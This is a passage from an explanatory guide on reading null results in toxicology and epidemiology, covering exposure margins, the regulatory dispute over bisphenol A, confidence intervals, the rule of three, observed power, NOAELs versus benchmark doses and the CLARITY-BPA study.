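Toxicologists often want a margin of at least 100. They allow a factor of 10 in case humans are more sensitive than the animals, and another 10 because some humans are more sensitive than others. Regulators usually use this margin to set a tolerable daily intake (TDI), the amount a person could take in every day for life without appreciable risk. In the example, the TDI would be 500 divided by 100, or 5 micrograms per kilogram. The European Food Safety Authority used the same factor for BPA in 2006, according to its *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public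 health*.

The seemingly comfortable adult margin of 1,000 depends on who takes in the substance and by which routes, and on how good the intake estimate is.

| Case (all invented) | Intake, micrograms per kg a day | Margin | At least 100? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, food only | 0.5 | 1,000 | Yes |
| Adults, if the true intake is ten times higher | 5 | 100 | Barely |
| Children, who eat more for their weight | 2 | 250 | Yes |
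| Children, with 1 microgram more through the skin | 3 | 167 | Yes |
| The same children, if the true intake is ten times higher | 30 | 17 | No |

Of the changes to the children's intake, only the tenfold error would bring the margin below 100 by itself. Children may also be more sensitive. If effects in the young began at 100 micrograms instead of 500, the margin for children exposed through food and skin would fall from 167 to 33, even if the intake estimate were accurate. For carcinogens that cause mutations, ATSDR adjusts for this by multiplying the calculated cancer risk by 10 for children under two and by 3 for those from two to fifteen.

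A margin is a ratio of two doses, not a probability, so a margin of 1,000 does not mean that one person in 1,000 will fall ill. A margin of 17 means that the gap between the two doses is too small to cover the usual allowances for uncertainty, not that anyone will fall ill.

### Detected but harmless, harmful but barely present

A chemical can turn up in 95% of people without harming them. If every adult in the example tested positive, their margin would still be 1,000. An unusually high reading doesn't prove harm either, because 5% of people are above the 95th percentile for every chemical, including harmless ones. A reading far above that percentile may be worth investigating because it suggests an unusual source.

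The opposite mistake is to clear a substance because a population with little exposure to it stayed healthy. Suppose a solvent contaminates the groundwater under a town of 10,000 people, but only 200 of them drink from wells, and the solvent raises their risk of an illness from 5% to 10%. The town would have about 510 cases, compared with 500 in a similar town with clean groundwater. The risk ratio would be 1.02, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.90 to 1.15.

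If the smallest harm of concern were a 20% increase, this study would appear to exclude it, but it would do so only for the average resident, who never drank the solvent. Among the 200 well users, ten extra people would have fallen ill. Studying more towns of the same kind would narrow the interval and make the false reassurance more convincing. Investigators can avoid this by first tracing the pathway and then studying the people it reaches.

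### How regulators disagreed over bisphenol A

Small amounts of bisphenol A (BPA) pass from plastic containers and can linings into food. In 2015 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) set a temporary tolerable daily intake (TDI) of 4,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. In 2023 it lowered the TDI 20,000-fold, to 0.2 nanograms per kilogram. The German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) rejected this value and derived a TDI of 200 nanograms per kilogram.

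The agencies did not dispute how much BPA people consume. Neither made a new estimate in 2023; both referred to EFSA's 2015 figures, which used data from 2008 to 2012. *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A* (Leist, Buettner and colleagues, 2024) gives the intake from food as roughly 100 to 400 nanograms per kilogram of body weight a day for adults and 200 to 900 for children. The table compares the highest of these with each TDI.

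| Assessment | Effect | Dose where effects begin, ng per kg a day | TDI | Highest child intake (900 ng) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFSA 2015 | Changed kidney weight in mice | 609,000 (converted to a human dose) | 4,000 | About a quarter of the TDI |
| EFSA 2023 | More of one type of immune cell in mice | 8.2 (converted to a human dose) | 0.2 | 4,500 times the TDI |
| BfR 2023 | Lower sperm count in rats | 26,000 (rat dose) | 200 | 4.5 times the TDI |

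On EFSA's 2023 figures, an adult who takes in 400 nanograms gets about 50 times the dose at which effects begin, a margin of 0.02. The US Food and Drug Administration reached almost the opposite conclusion. It kept 5 million nanograms as the dose without adverse effects in rodents, according to COT (2026), a statement from the UK's Committee on Toxicity. At the European intakes, that dose gives even the most exposed children a margin of about 5,500.

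EFSA's value depends on one mouse experiment. Researchers gave pregnant and nursing mice BPA in their drinking water and examined their offspring's spleens. In the female offspring, Th17 cells, which take part in inflammation, rose from about 1.2% of the cells counted to 2.1% at the middle dose and 3.2% at the highest. The mice were not ill. EFSA accepted that nobody had shown that the extra cells cause disease. But it argued that Th17 cells are involved in psoriasis, asthma and other inflammatory conditions, and that a change on the way to a disease can count as adverse.

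The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which regulates medicines whose packaging may contain BPA, wanted direct evidence that the change leads to illness. In EMA (2023), a joint paper on the disagreement, the two agencies concluded that they could not reconcile their positions because their purposes, methods and definitions of harm differed. Drug trials did not settle the matter. BfR pointed out that medicines counteracting Th17 cells had failed against several of the diseases in question, while EFSA cited successes against chronic inflammation of the body's linings.

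The critics also relied on a null result from a large US programme, which gave rats BPA from the womb until age two, at doses up to 25 million nanograms per kilogram a day. It tested for more than 530 possible effects on the immune system and found no adverse ones. This is good evidence against gross damage to the immune system in rats, but EFSA replied that the programme had not measured Th17 cells in mice. The result therefore belongs under "not tested" for that effect.

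BfR objected more strongly to how EFSA converted the dose from mice to humans. EFSA divided the mouse dose by about 65, a factor based on a study that measured BPA in mouse blood for only an hour, with one or two mice per time point. BfR estimated that this choice alone made the TDI 10 to 100 times too low. But correcting it would raise the TDI only to between 2 and 20 nanograms, and the lowest estimate of adult intake would still be at least five times that. Most of the practical disagreement is therefore about whether the change in immune cells counts as harm.

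The mouse experiment used polycarbonate cages, which can release BPA, and nobody had tested the feed for BPA, so the true dose is unknown. If the treated and untreated mice had the same cages and feed, BPA from these sources would not explain the difference between them, but the effect would have begun at a higher dose than the researchers recorded. Leist and colleagues add that nobody had independently confirmed the finding. The joint paper contradicts this by citing later mouse studies with effects in the same dose range, and EMA did not dispute those studies.

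EFSA has defenders. *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority*, a perspective article, judges that the weight of evidence supports the lower TDI and welcomes EFSA's use of independent academic studies. *The Conflict between Regulatory Agencies* (2024) points out that earlier assessments relied on industry-funded studies. Both points are reasonable, but neither provides the missing evidence linking the extra cells to disease.

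BfR's limit does not show that BPA is safe either. On the old data, adults with the highest intakes exceed it twofold. Urine measurements suggested that EFSA's overall intake estimate was two to four times too high. If the full correction applied to food alone, the highest child intake would fall to about 225 nanograms, which is just above BfR's limit and still more than 1,000 times EFSA's. BfR expects that intakes have fallen since, but it has called for current measurements in food, and without them its own method cannot settle whether high consumers are at risk.

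The European Union adopted a ban on BPA in materials that touch food in December 2024, with an 18-month phase-out for most uses. In the UK, the Committee on Toxicity adopted BfR's value, and its *Position paper on bisphenol A* describes the German approach as more scientifically robust than EFSA's. The UK's Food Standards Agency still consulted on a similar ban until December 2025. The two UK decisions are compatible because a regulator can reject the lowest TDI and still find the remaining margin too small.

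## Work out which effects the study was large enough to detect

A study may have been too small to reveal a serious harm, even if a meaningful dose reached the people in it and they seemed as healthy as everyone else. The quickest check is to compare the end of the confidence interval on the harmful side with the smallest harm of concern.

### Reading the interval against the harm

In a hypothetical study, 30 of 1,000 people who used a substance fell ill, compared with 25 of 1,000 who did not. The difference is 5 cases per 1,000. Its standard error is roughly how much it would vary by chance if researchers repeated the study. For proportions p₁ and p₂ in two groups of n people each, the standard error is the square root of p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n, which here is 7.3 cases per 1,000. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the difference, from 9 fewer cases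 per 1,000 to 19 more.

If the regulator had set the smallest harm of concern at 10 extra cases per 1,000, the result would be inconclusive, because the confidence interval extends to 19. Many reports would instead conclude that the substance made no difference, because the p value is 0.49. With a threshold of 20, the study would just exclude a harm of that size. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many people.

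A study can be informative about benefit but inconclusive about harm. The results of the trial of N95 respirators probably ruled out a worthwhile benefit, but Hemming and Taljaard noted that the interval estimate included increases in risk that might matter clinically.

*Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence* (Altman and Bland, 2004), a letter to the BMJ, criticised a trial that tested whether removing children's adenoids prevents further ear infections. The investigators concluded that the operation was not effective and could not be recommended, but the confidence interval was compatible with an absolute reduction in risk of 18 percentage points, which would spare more than one child in six. The investigators had been looking for a 25% reduction. If they also meant that in absolute terms, the trial excluded a benefit of that size, but not a smaller one that many parents would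 want.

The other trial, by Kariminia and colleagues, asked pregnant women to do a pelvic rocking exercise on their hands and knees, to reduce the number of babies born in a posterior position (facing the mother's front). *Randomised controlled trial of effect of hands and knees posturing* reported that 8.1% of babies in the exercise group and 7.8% in the control group were posterior at birth, a difference of 0.3 percentage points (interval −1.8 to 2.4). The investigators concluded that the exercise "did not reduce" posterior births, and the BMJ headlined its summary (2004) *Pelvic rocking exercise does not help the baby to rotate*.

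At the favourable end of that interval, the exercise would cut the rate by nearly a quarter, from 7.8% to 6.0%. This conclusion is still easier to defend than the one about adenoids, because even a reduction that large would spare only about one woman in 55.

Researchers can report an interval without using it this way. *The reporting of p values, confidence intervals and statistical significance*, a survey of papers in *Preventive Veterinary Medicine* from 1997 to 2017, found that researchers did not interpret most of the intervals they reported. In 61% of the discussion sections that contained intervals, they treated at least some of them as significance tests, checking only whether the interval included "no effect".

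That habit can create disagreements where the data hardly differ. For example, two hypothetical studies might both find a risk ratio of 1.20, with confidence intervals of 1.02 to 1.41 and 0.98 to 1.47. The first team reports a harm and the second reports none, although neither can exclude a 40% increase in risk. *How confidence intervals become confusion intervals* (McCormack, Vandermeer and Allan, 2013) describes three such medical controversies, including one about a drug's possible harm.

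### When nobody was harmed

If no harmful events occurred, the formula above breaks down, because it gives a standard error of zero. The evaluator can instead ask how common the harm could be without showing up. Suppose each person has the same probability r of suffering it, independently of everyone else. The chance that one person escapes is 1 − r, and the chance that all n people escape is (1 − r)ⁿ. The largest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing no cases satisfies (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so:

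r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For all but very small studies this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand called this the rule of three in a 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

| People or animals observed, with no cases | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
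| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A toxicologist who finds no tumours in 50 dosed rats cannot rule out that the dose causes tumours in one rat in 18. A drug company that sees no liver failure in 3,000 trial participants who took its drug can rule out rates above about 1 in 1,000. If ten million people then take the drug in the same way, the trial results are still compatible with up to about 10,000 cases of liver failure.

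The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate of the number of cases, which may be zero. But the trial provides very little evidence about rates well below the bound. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the company would have had a 74% chance of seeing no cases among its 3,000 participants, yet there would be about 1,000 cases among ten million users.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to keyhole surgery, which was then spreading quickly. They collected published series of appendix and gallbladder operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper bounds on the risk ranged from 0.4% for a series of about 750 patients to 12% for a series of about 25. One paper had called keyhole appendix surgery "the method of choice", but Eypasch and colleagues considered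 such statements premature or even irresponsible when they rested on a single series.

Software may print a higher bound than the rule gives. An ordinary 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, but when there are no cases the lower end is zero and only the upper end can be wrong. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains that the result is therefore a 97.5% bound. With no cases in 50 animals, that bound is 7.1%, while the 95% bound is 5.8%. Both figures are correct, but an evaluator who compares two studies should use the same version for both.

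The rule also causes trouble when people use its upper bound in further calculations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an established drug injures 5 in 1,000 users and a new one has injured none of the 300 people who have tried it. The bound for the new drug is 10 in 1,000. A regulator who treated that as the expected rate would choose the established drug, which is known to injure people, over one that has injured nobody so far. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such caution can backfire. It recommends combining the data with what is already known, for example about similar drugs, and carrying the whole range of uncertainty into the decision. This is sound advice where good prior knowledge exists, but for a new kind of substance the answer may depend mostly on who chose the prior.

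*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism of upper bounds on risk compounds when analysts combine several of them. If none of ten different harms occurred among 3,000 people, the upper bound for each is 1 in 1,000, and adding them gives 10 in 1,000. But because nobody suffered any of the ten, the upper bound on the risk of suffering at least one is still 1 in 1,000. The same arithmetic applies when an AI system fails none of n safety tests, provided that the tests are independent and resemble real use.

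### When the illness has other causes

The rule of three suits harms that almost never happen without exposure to the substance. Most illnesses also occur in people who were never exposed, which makes extra cases much harder to detect. If 1% of people would have a heart attack anyway, we would expect about 30 heart attacks among 3,000 people taking a harmless drug. A drug that caused one extra heart attack per 1,000 users would raise the expected number to about 33, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

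Researchers can estimate how many people they need in each group from the background rate p₁ and the rate p₂ that they want to detect:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 to a power of 80%.

| Background rate | People per group to detect a doubling | People per group to detect a 20% rise |
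|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 3,800 |
| 1% | 2,300 | 42,700 |
| 0.1% | 23,500 | 431,000 |

Each tenfold fall in the background rate raises the required number of participants roughly tenfold or more, because power depends mainly on how many cases occur. In both of the lower rows, a study large enough to detect a doubling of the background rate would have about 23 expected cases in the unexposed group and 46 or 47 in the exposed group. A study with 20,000 participants may record only a dozen illnesses, so an evaluator should look for the number of cases first. Altman and Bland warned in 1995 that p values may mislead where risks are small, because the confidence intervals are likely to be wide.

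The drug that causes one extra heart attack per 1,000 users would raise the rate from 1% to 1.1%. A trial would need about 163,000 people per group to have 80% power to detect that increase. Among ten million users, the drug would cause 10,000 extra cases, as many as in the liver failure example, but hardly any trial would be large enough to detect the effect.

### Why power calculated from the result adds nothing

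After a non-significant result, researchers often calculate the study's power to show that the study was large enough. Many base the calculation on the effect they just observed. The result, called "observed power", is the probability that a study like theirs would reach significance if the true effect equaled the observed one.

Hoenig and Heisey (2001) showed in *The Abuse of Power* that observed power is the p value in another form. They found articles in 19 applied journals that recommended calculating power after the experiment, and at least two journals had policies asking for it. Common statistics programs printed observed power automatically.

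For a standard two-sided test, a p value of 0.05 always gives an observed power of about 50%, because if the true effect lies exactly on the threshold of significance, about half of repeated studies will land above it and half below. A p value of 0.2 gives 25%, and 0.5 gives 10%, whether the study had 50 participants or 50,000. In ordinary tests, observed power after a non-significant result is therefore always low, so no researcher can correctly report a null result with high observed power.

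Observed power does not distinguish between the two hypothetical studies at the start, which both have a risk ratio of 1.0. Both have an observed power of 5%, the lowest possible value, although one rules out a 20% rise in illness and the other is compatible with a tripling.

Ranking null results by observed power can even put them in the wrong order. Suppose two experiments both find an increase of 2 units in some marker of damage, with standard errors of 1.1 and 2.0. The p values are 0.07 and 0.32, and the observed powers are 44% and 17%. The first experiment came much closer to demonstrating harm, but someone who believes that a null result means more when power is high would take it as the better evidence of safety. Hoenig and Heisey called this the "power approach paradox".

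### Power for an effect chosen independently

A power calculation is informative when the effect size is set independently of the study's result. Lenth (2001), in *Guidelines for effective sample size determination*, gives the example of researchers whose goal is to detect a fall in blood pressure of 15 mm Hg. They expect a standard deviation of 20 mm Hg from past experience and choose a power of 80%, so they need a little over 20 people per group.

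An outsider can make the same calculation years later. Altman and Bland did so for the octreotide trial, using the difference its investigators were looking for. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026), a blog post, cites a 2024 paper by Giner-Sorolla and colleagues to argue that critics of observed power should not condemn every power analysis done after data collection. That seems right, because the calculation's validity depends on where the effect size comes from rather than when the analysis is done.

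Hoenig and Heisey also rejected these calculations as a way to interpret results. They criticized the psychologist Jacob Cohen's argument that if a study had high power to detect an effect of some size and found nothing significant, readers could conclude, with a known risk of error, that the true effect was smaller. This reasoning leaves out what the study observed.

Two hypothetical trials each compare 2,300 users of a substance with 2,300 non-users, which gives 80% power to detect a doubling of the illness rate from 1%. In each trial, 23 of the non-users fall ill.

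| Trial | Cases among users | p value | Risk ratio and 95% interval | Excludes a doubling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23 | 1.0 | 1.0 (0.56 to 1.78) | Yes |
| B | 36 | 0.09 | 1.57 (0.93 to 2.63) | No |

Cohen's argument would rule out a doubling in both trials, because they had the same power and neither result was significant. But trial B's interval does not rule out a doubling. Hoenig and Heisey give a more extreme example, in which the 95% interval ran from −0.01 to 4.01 and the test had about 97% power to detect a true effect of 4. The power calculation suggested that an effect of 4 was very unlikely, even though the interval included it.

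In *“The Abuse of Power” by J. M. Hoenig and D. M. Heisey*, vgherard (2024) argues that the smallest effect a study could reliably have detected is a decent rough guide to its uncertainty, but agrees that the confidence interval is a better one. When the interval is available, evaluators should use it to decide which effects the study excludes. Power for an independently chosen effect shows whether a study was worth running and whether its null result was predictable. It is also useful when a report gives the sample size but no interval. Halsey's (2025) guide for biologists, *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, offers both confidence intervals and equivalence tests, which compare the data with a margin set in advance, as ways to investigate whether a meaningful effect is absent.

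### The "no-effect" dose in animal studies

Toxicologists face the same difficulty at each dose they test. In a typical study, they give groups of animals different doses and compare each group with untreated controls. The no-observed-adverse-effect level, or NOAEL, is usually the highest tested dose at which the harm was not significantly more common than in the controls. Regulators often divide it by 100 to set a tolerable daily intake.

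The no observed adverse effect level (NOAEL) is only a dose at which one particular study did not detect harm. The Committee on Toxicity's *Benchmark Dose Modelling in a UK Chemical Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) cites the toxicologist Wout Slob, who calls it a "prominent misconception" that the NOAEL reflects a dose without effects. A study with fewer animals per group has less power to detect harm, so higher doses appear to have no effect.

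A hypothetical substance makes 10% of animals ill at 10 mg per kilogram of body weight, 20% at 30 mg and 50% at 100 mg, while no controls fall ill. Three laboratories each test it with a different group size, and all observe exactly these percentages.

| Animals per group | Lowest dose with a significant effect | NOAEL | NOAEL divided by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 mg | 30 mg | 0.3 mg |
| 50 | 30 mg | 10 mg | 0.1 mg |
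| 100 | 10 mg | None; every tested dose had a significant effect | None |

If two of ten dosed animals fall ill and none of ten controls do, the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.47), so a dose that made a fifth of the animals ill becomes the "no-effect" level. Smaller studies also yield more permissive limits, which discourages companies from running larger and better ones, as the Committee on Toxicity notes.

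Evidence from environmental toxicology suggests that the effects hidden at such doses can be large. Crane and Newman (2000), in *What Level of Effect Is a No Observed Effect?*, examined the equivalent measure for water pollutants, the no-observed-effect concentration. They fitted curves to data from 13 fish growth tests to estimate how much the pollutant had slowed growth at that concentration. The median reduction was 10.5%, and the estimates ranged from about 3% to 38%. They also reviewed a power analysis of standard tests on an earthworm and a springtail, in which four out of five tests would have missed a 20% drop.

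Crane and Newman also analysed one set of data on deaths among fathead minnows with three different statistical tests. The most powerful test gave a no-effect concentration of 128 units, at which their curve predicted that 19% of the fish would die. A commonly used test gave 256 units, with 34% predicted to die, and the least powerful gave more than 512 units, with over half predicted to die. The choice of test alone can therefore change a supposedly safe concentration more than fourfold. This is a single dataset, and Crane and Newman had few studies to draw on, so their figures cannot be used to estimate how much harm a typical rat study would miss.

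### What benchmark doses change

In the main alternative, toxicologists first choose an effect size, called the benchmark response, such as illness in an extra 10% of animals. They then fit a curve to the results from all the doses and find the benchmark dose, where the curve reaches that response. Because the data are uncertain, they calculate a confidence interval around this dose and normally use its lower end, the BMDL, as the starting point for setting limits.

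For the invented substance, a simple curve that rises steadily from zero risk and levels off towards 100% gives these results for a 10% response.

| Animals per group | NOAEL | Benchmark dose | BMDL (95% lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 mg | 14 mg | 8 mg |
| 50 | 10 mg | 14 mg | 11 mg |
| 100 | None | 14 mg | 12 mg |

Every laboratory gets the same best estimate because they all observed the same percentages. The smallest study now gives the strictest starting point because its interval is widest, and a company that pays for more animals can expect a higher limit if the substance is safe enough to justify one. The method also produces a starting point for the largest study, where no tested dose qualifies as a NOAEL.

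The Committee on Toxicity lists further advantages of the benchmark dose. A NOAEL must be one of the doses tested, so a study that used 10, 30 and 100 mg cannot give a NOAEL of 14 mg. The NOAEL also effectively relies on only the control group and one other group, whereas the benchmark dose curve uses data from every group. Toxicologists can also compare benchmark doses for different substances if they use the same response for each.

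Critics object that a benchmark dose is, by definition, a dose that causes harm, and some have suggested that regulators should apply larger safety factors when they start from one. EFSA replied in 2017 that the NOAEL does not guarantee an absence of harm either. It concluded from an analysis of US animal studies that BMDLs at the default responses coincide with NOAELs on average, so limits based on them should be about as protective. This refutes the claim that benchmark doses are generally less safe than NOAELs. It does not show that either is protective enough, and an average can hide large differences for particular substances.

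Choosing the response, like choosing the smallest harm of concern, is a judgement about consequences. An extra 10% is convenient because animal studies can usually measure it, but nobody would accept an illness in one in ten people. Regulators rely on the safety factors to bring the human risk far below that, but the study provides no direct evidence that the factors are large enough to do so.

Choosing a much lower benchmark response would not solve this, because the benchmark dose would then depend heavily on which curve is fitted. For a 10% response, the simple curve gives a benchmark dose of about 14 mg, and a more flexible curve that also fits the invented data gives about 11 mg. For a 1% response, they give 1.4 mg and 0.7 mg, a twofold difference. Even the largest of the three studies had no data below 10 mg that could show which curve is right.

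The NOAEL avoids this problem because it requires no curve, and Crane and Newman acknowledged that it is easy to calculate and understand. However, people who use it as a safe level must assume a threshold below which the substance does nothing, and a non-significant result at one dose cannot establish that. Better benchmark estimates would need more doses, particularly low ones. According to the Committee on Toxicity, animal studies often test few doses, with many animals at each, because international guidance has by default aimed at detecting significant effects.

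## Check whether the design could have shown the harm

A study with more participants gives a narrower confidence interval, but it can still miss a harm if the researchers measured the wrong thing, stopped before the harm appeared, or compared two groups with nearly the same exposure. IARC's *The role of epidemiology in cancer hazard identification* defines a study's informativeness as its ability to show an effect when there is one and no effect when there is none. Before IARC concludes that the evidence suggests an agent does not cause a particular cancer, well-conducted studies with adequate statistical power must have found no increase in that cancer at any exposure level, and reviewers must be able to rule out bias as the reason.

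An evaluator can usually use the methods section to check the controls, endpoints, length of follow-up and choice of species or population. Exposure contrast and loss of participants take longer to check because many reports leave out the necessary numbers.

### Positive controls and assay sensitivity

The international drug-trial guideline ICH E10, published in the United States as FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. If one treatment beats another, the trial had assay sensitivity. If a trial finds no difference, the result usually doesn't show whether the trial could have detected one. Even well-run trials often fail to show that established drugs for depression and angina work better than a placebo.

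The guideline is mainly about benefits, but it applies the same reasoning to trials that aim to show no difference in a safety measurement. Assessors can look for indirect evidence of assay sensitivity by checking whether similar past trials regularly detected such effects and whether this trial was run as well as they were, with few dropouts and with patients taking their medicine.

A positive control, a case known to produce the effect, directly tests whether a study can detect that effect. For example, when drug companies test whether a new medicine disturbs the heart's rhythm, they often give some volunteers moxifloxacin, an antibiotic known to lengthen one phase of the heartbeat slightly. If the trial doesn't detect that change, nobody should trust its null result for the new medicine.

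A positive control's effect has to be about as small as the effect in question. *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices*, a critique of BPA testing, describes a mouse study in which the positive control, the natural oestrogen estradiol, worked only at 100 to 200 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day. BPA is typically about 1,000 times weaker at the main oestrogen receptors, so, according to the critique, these mice could not have been expected to react to BPA below 10,000 to 100,000 micrograms, far more than people take in. The response to estradiol showed only that the mice could react to a very strong dose.

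### The oestrogen control in CLARITY-BPA

The large US rat study that critics cited against Europe's strict BPA limit was the core study of the CLARITY-BPA programme. Government toxicologists ran a standard two-year test, and university laboratories examined other offspring of the same dosed mothers. According to the National Toxicology Program's *NTP Research Report on the CLARITY-BPA Core Study* (2018), the rats received between 2.5 and 25,000 micrograms of BPA per kilogram a day, starting in the womb. Some were dosed for life and others only until weaning at three weeks. Each two-year BPA group had 46 to 50 animals of each sex.

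Many of BPA's reported effects resemble those of oestrogen, so the toxicologists gave further groups ethinyl estradiol, the oestrogen in many contraceptive pills, at 0.05 or 0.5 micrograms per kilogram. The higher dose is about what a 60 kg woman gets from a 30-microgram pill. By 16 weeks, that dose had put more than 90% of the females into prolonged oestrus, and at two years they had more mammary cancers than the controls. BPA produced no consistent pattern of effects below 25,000 micrograms per kilogram. At that dose, it may have affected the female reproductive tract and the male pituitary gland.

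The oestrogen had an effect in some parts of the study but not in others. Where it had none, the BPA result belongs under "not tested".

| Part of the study | Response to oestrogen | What a null result for BPA means |
|---|---|---|
| Females dosed for life | Clear at 0.5 micrograms, little at 0.05 | Evidence against an oestrogen-like effect as strong as that of the higher dose |
| Males dosed for life | Few effects at either dose | Weak evidence about oestrogen-like effects |
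| Both sexes, dosed until weaning | No oestrogen group, mainly for lack of space | Sensitivity to early exposure unknown |

The missing control matters because the most worrying tumour result came from the rats dosed only until weaning. Among females given 2.5 micrograms of BPA, 22% developed mammary cancer, compared with 6% of controls (p = 0.016). With about 50 rats in each group, the risk ratio is 3.7, with a confidence interval of roughly 1.1 to 12. The National Toxicology Program doubted that BPA was responsible. Higher doses and lifelong dosing did not produce the same increase, and the rats had no matching non-cancerous changes. The study also made so many comparisons that some would reach significance by chance. These are good reasons for doubt, but nobody knows how often a known oestrogen would have caused such tumours on the same schedule.

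The toxicologists also compared the tumour rate with limited data on control animals from earlier experiments. Critics have called such comparisons unreliable, and FDA (2022) replied that it had relied on them very little when interpreting the study.

### The dispute over the rats

Frederick vom Saal, a University of Missouri biologist who took part in the programme, argues that its design favoured a null result. In *Flaws in design, execution and interpretation limit CLARITY‐BPA's value for risk assessments* (2019), he says the strain of rat used was insensitive to oestrogen. He also objects to the stress of daily dosing by stomach tube, the lack of controls that were not dosed this way, and incomplete checks for BPA contamination. An earlier 90-day study at the same laboratory did include controls that were not dosed by tube.

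Defenders point to the oestrogen groups. *Scientific discrepancies in European regulatory proposals on endocrine disruptors* emphasises that the oestrogen clearly affected oestrogen-sensitive endpoints, while low doses of BPA had no consistent effects on them. In the 90-day study, the same strain also responded to BPA at 100,000 and 300,000 micrograms, in ways consistent with a weak oestrogen.

The females reacted to the equivalent of a contraceptive pill, so "insensitive" is too strong a word for them. But this positive control does not validate the null results at the lowest BPA doses. If BPA is 1,000 times weaker than ethinyl estradiol, 2.5 micrograms of it would act like 0.0025 micrograms of the hormone, a twentieth of a dose that already had little effect. The rats could not be expected to show an effect that small. If 2.5 micrograms of BPA is harmful, the harm probably comes from a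 mechanism other than ordinary oestrogen action, and an oestrogen may be the wrong positive control for that mechanism.

Contamination was a smaller problem for comparisons between groups. The feed contained less than 3 parts per billion of BPA. A rat that ate a tenth of its weight each day would get at most 0.3 micrograms per kilogram of body weight, about an eighth of the lowest dose. But European adults were estimated to get about that much from food, so an effect that occurs at everyday human intakes could also have been present in the controls.

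The university laboratories reported different results. *Data integration, analysis, and interpretation of eight academic CLARITY-BPA studies* (2020) concludes that early exposure can harm the brain, prostate, ovary, heart and other organs, often at 2.5 micrograms. The paper takes the fact that different laboratories found effects in several organs of the same animals as a sign that the effects are real. This is some support, but a chance oddity in the shared control group could affect every laboratory's results, so the laboratories do not replicate each other as separate experiments would.

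At the other extreme, Badding, Aly and Sondenheimer (2025), in *Determining a NOAEL for the consortium linking academic and regulatory insights*, propose 25,000 micrograms as the no-effect level. Two of them work for the consultancy Exponent and one for Covestro, a plastics manufacturer. They accept that BPA may have caused ovarian cysts, since the oestrogen did too, but they do not consider the cysts adverse, partly because the increase was absent at two years. That absence is weaker evidence than it looks because, as they write themselves, such cysts become common as rats age, so a high background could have hidden the increase.

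### What the researchers measured

The two halves of CLARITY-BPA reached different conclusions partly because they measured different things. The core study examined organ weights, blood, and tissue under the microscope, while the university laboratories studied molecular and disease-related changes. A null result covers only the endpoints the researchers measured.

A trial can make a drug look better than it is by counting some serious events and leaving out others. Clot-dissolving drugs reduce deaths after a heart attack but increase strokes from bleeding. FDA points out that a more active version might look better than an older drug if a trial counted only deaths, but worse if it also counted disabling strokes. IARC found sufficient evidence that the breast cancer drug tamoxifen causes cancer of the womb lining, and evidence suggesting that it does not cause breast cancer. A study that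 counted only breast cancers would therefore have missed the hazard.

Counting all outcomes together can hide a large increase in one of them. If a substance triples the rate of a cancer that makes up 1% of all cases, the total rises by only 2%, and even a very large study may report no increase in cancer.

### How long they waited

A short study can miss a harm that takes decades to appear. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen, usually appears 20 to 50 years after first exposure to asbestos. If researchers followed 10,000 newly hired asbestos workers for ten years, they would collect nearly 100,000 person-years and probably see no mesothelioma. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of about 3 cases per 100,000 person-years, which would be correct for the first decade but would not help predict the rate in later decades.

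Evaluators should therefore check how many people were followed beyond the likely delay, not the total person-years. Where the delay is unknown, as with most new substances, a positive control can help. In CLARITY-BPA, the oestrogen used as a positive control had caused mammary gland overgrowth by one year, but mammary cancers increased only at two years. A one-year study would have missed this increase even in the group known to be at risk.

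### Which species and which people

Thalidomide, a sedative sold from 1957 and taken by many women for morning sickness, caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies. The manufacturer had not properly tested it in pregnant animals before selling it. When researchers later did, the characteristic defects appeared in rabbits and monkeys but largely not in rats and mice, so a larger rat study would have increased false confidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy.

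Toxicologists can reduce this risk by choosing animals that respond to known agents of the same type. *Flawed Experimental Design Reveals the Need for Guidelines* (2010), a critique of another BPA study in rats, quotes the National Toxicology Program's 2001 advice to select animals on this basis, "not on convenience and familiarity". A strain can be sensitive to one chemical and resistant to another, so a positive control could have helped in the thalidomide tests only if it caused limb defects through a similar mechanism.

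A null result in healthy men is weak evidence of safety for pregnant women, infants or patients with liver disease. Trials often exclude the people most likely to suffer harm, and the list of exclusions shows who remains untested.

### When the groups had similar exposure

A study that compares people with different exposures can find little harm if their exposures differ only slightly or if many people are put in the wrong group. In an invented population of 10,000, 3,000 people are exposed to a chemical that doubles their risk of an illness from 1% to 2%. The researchers' records correctly identify 60% of exposed people (the sensitivity) and 90% of unexposed people (the specificity).

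| | Recorded as exposed | Recorded as unexposed |
|---|---|---|
| Truly exposed | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| Truly unexposed | 700 | 6,300 |
| Total | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Cases | 36 + 7 = 43 | 24 + 63 = 87 |
| Measured risk | 1.72% | 1.16% |

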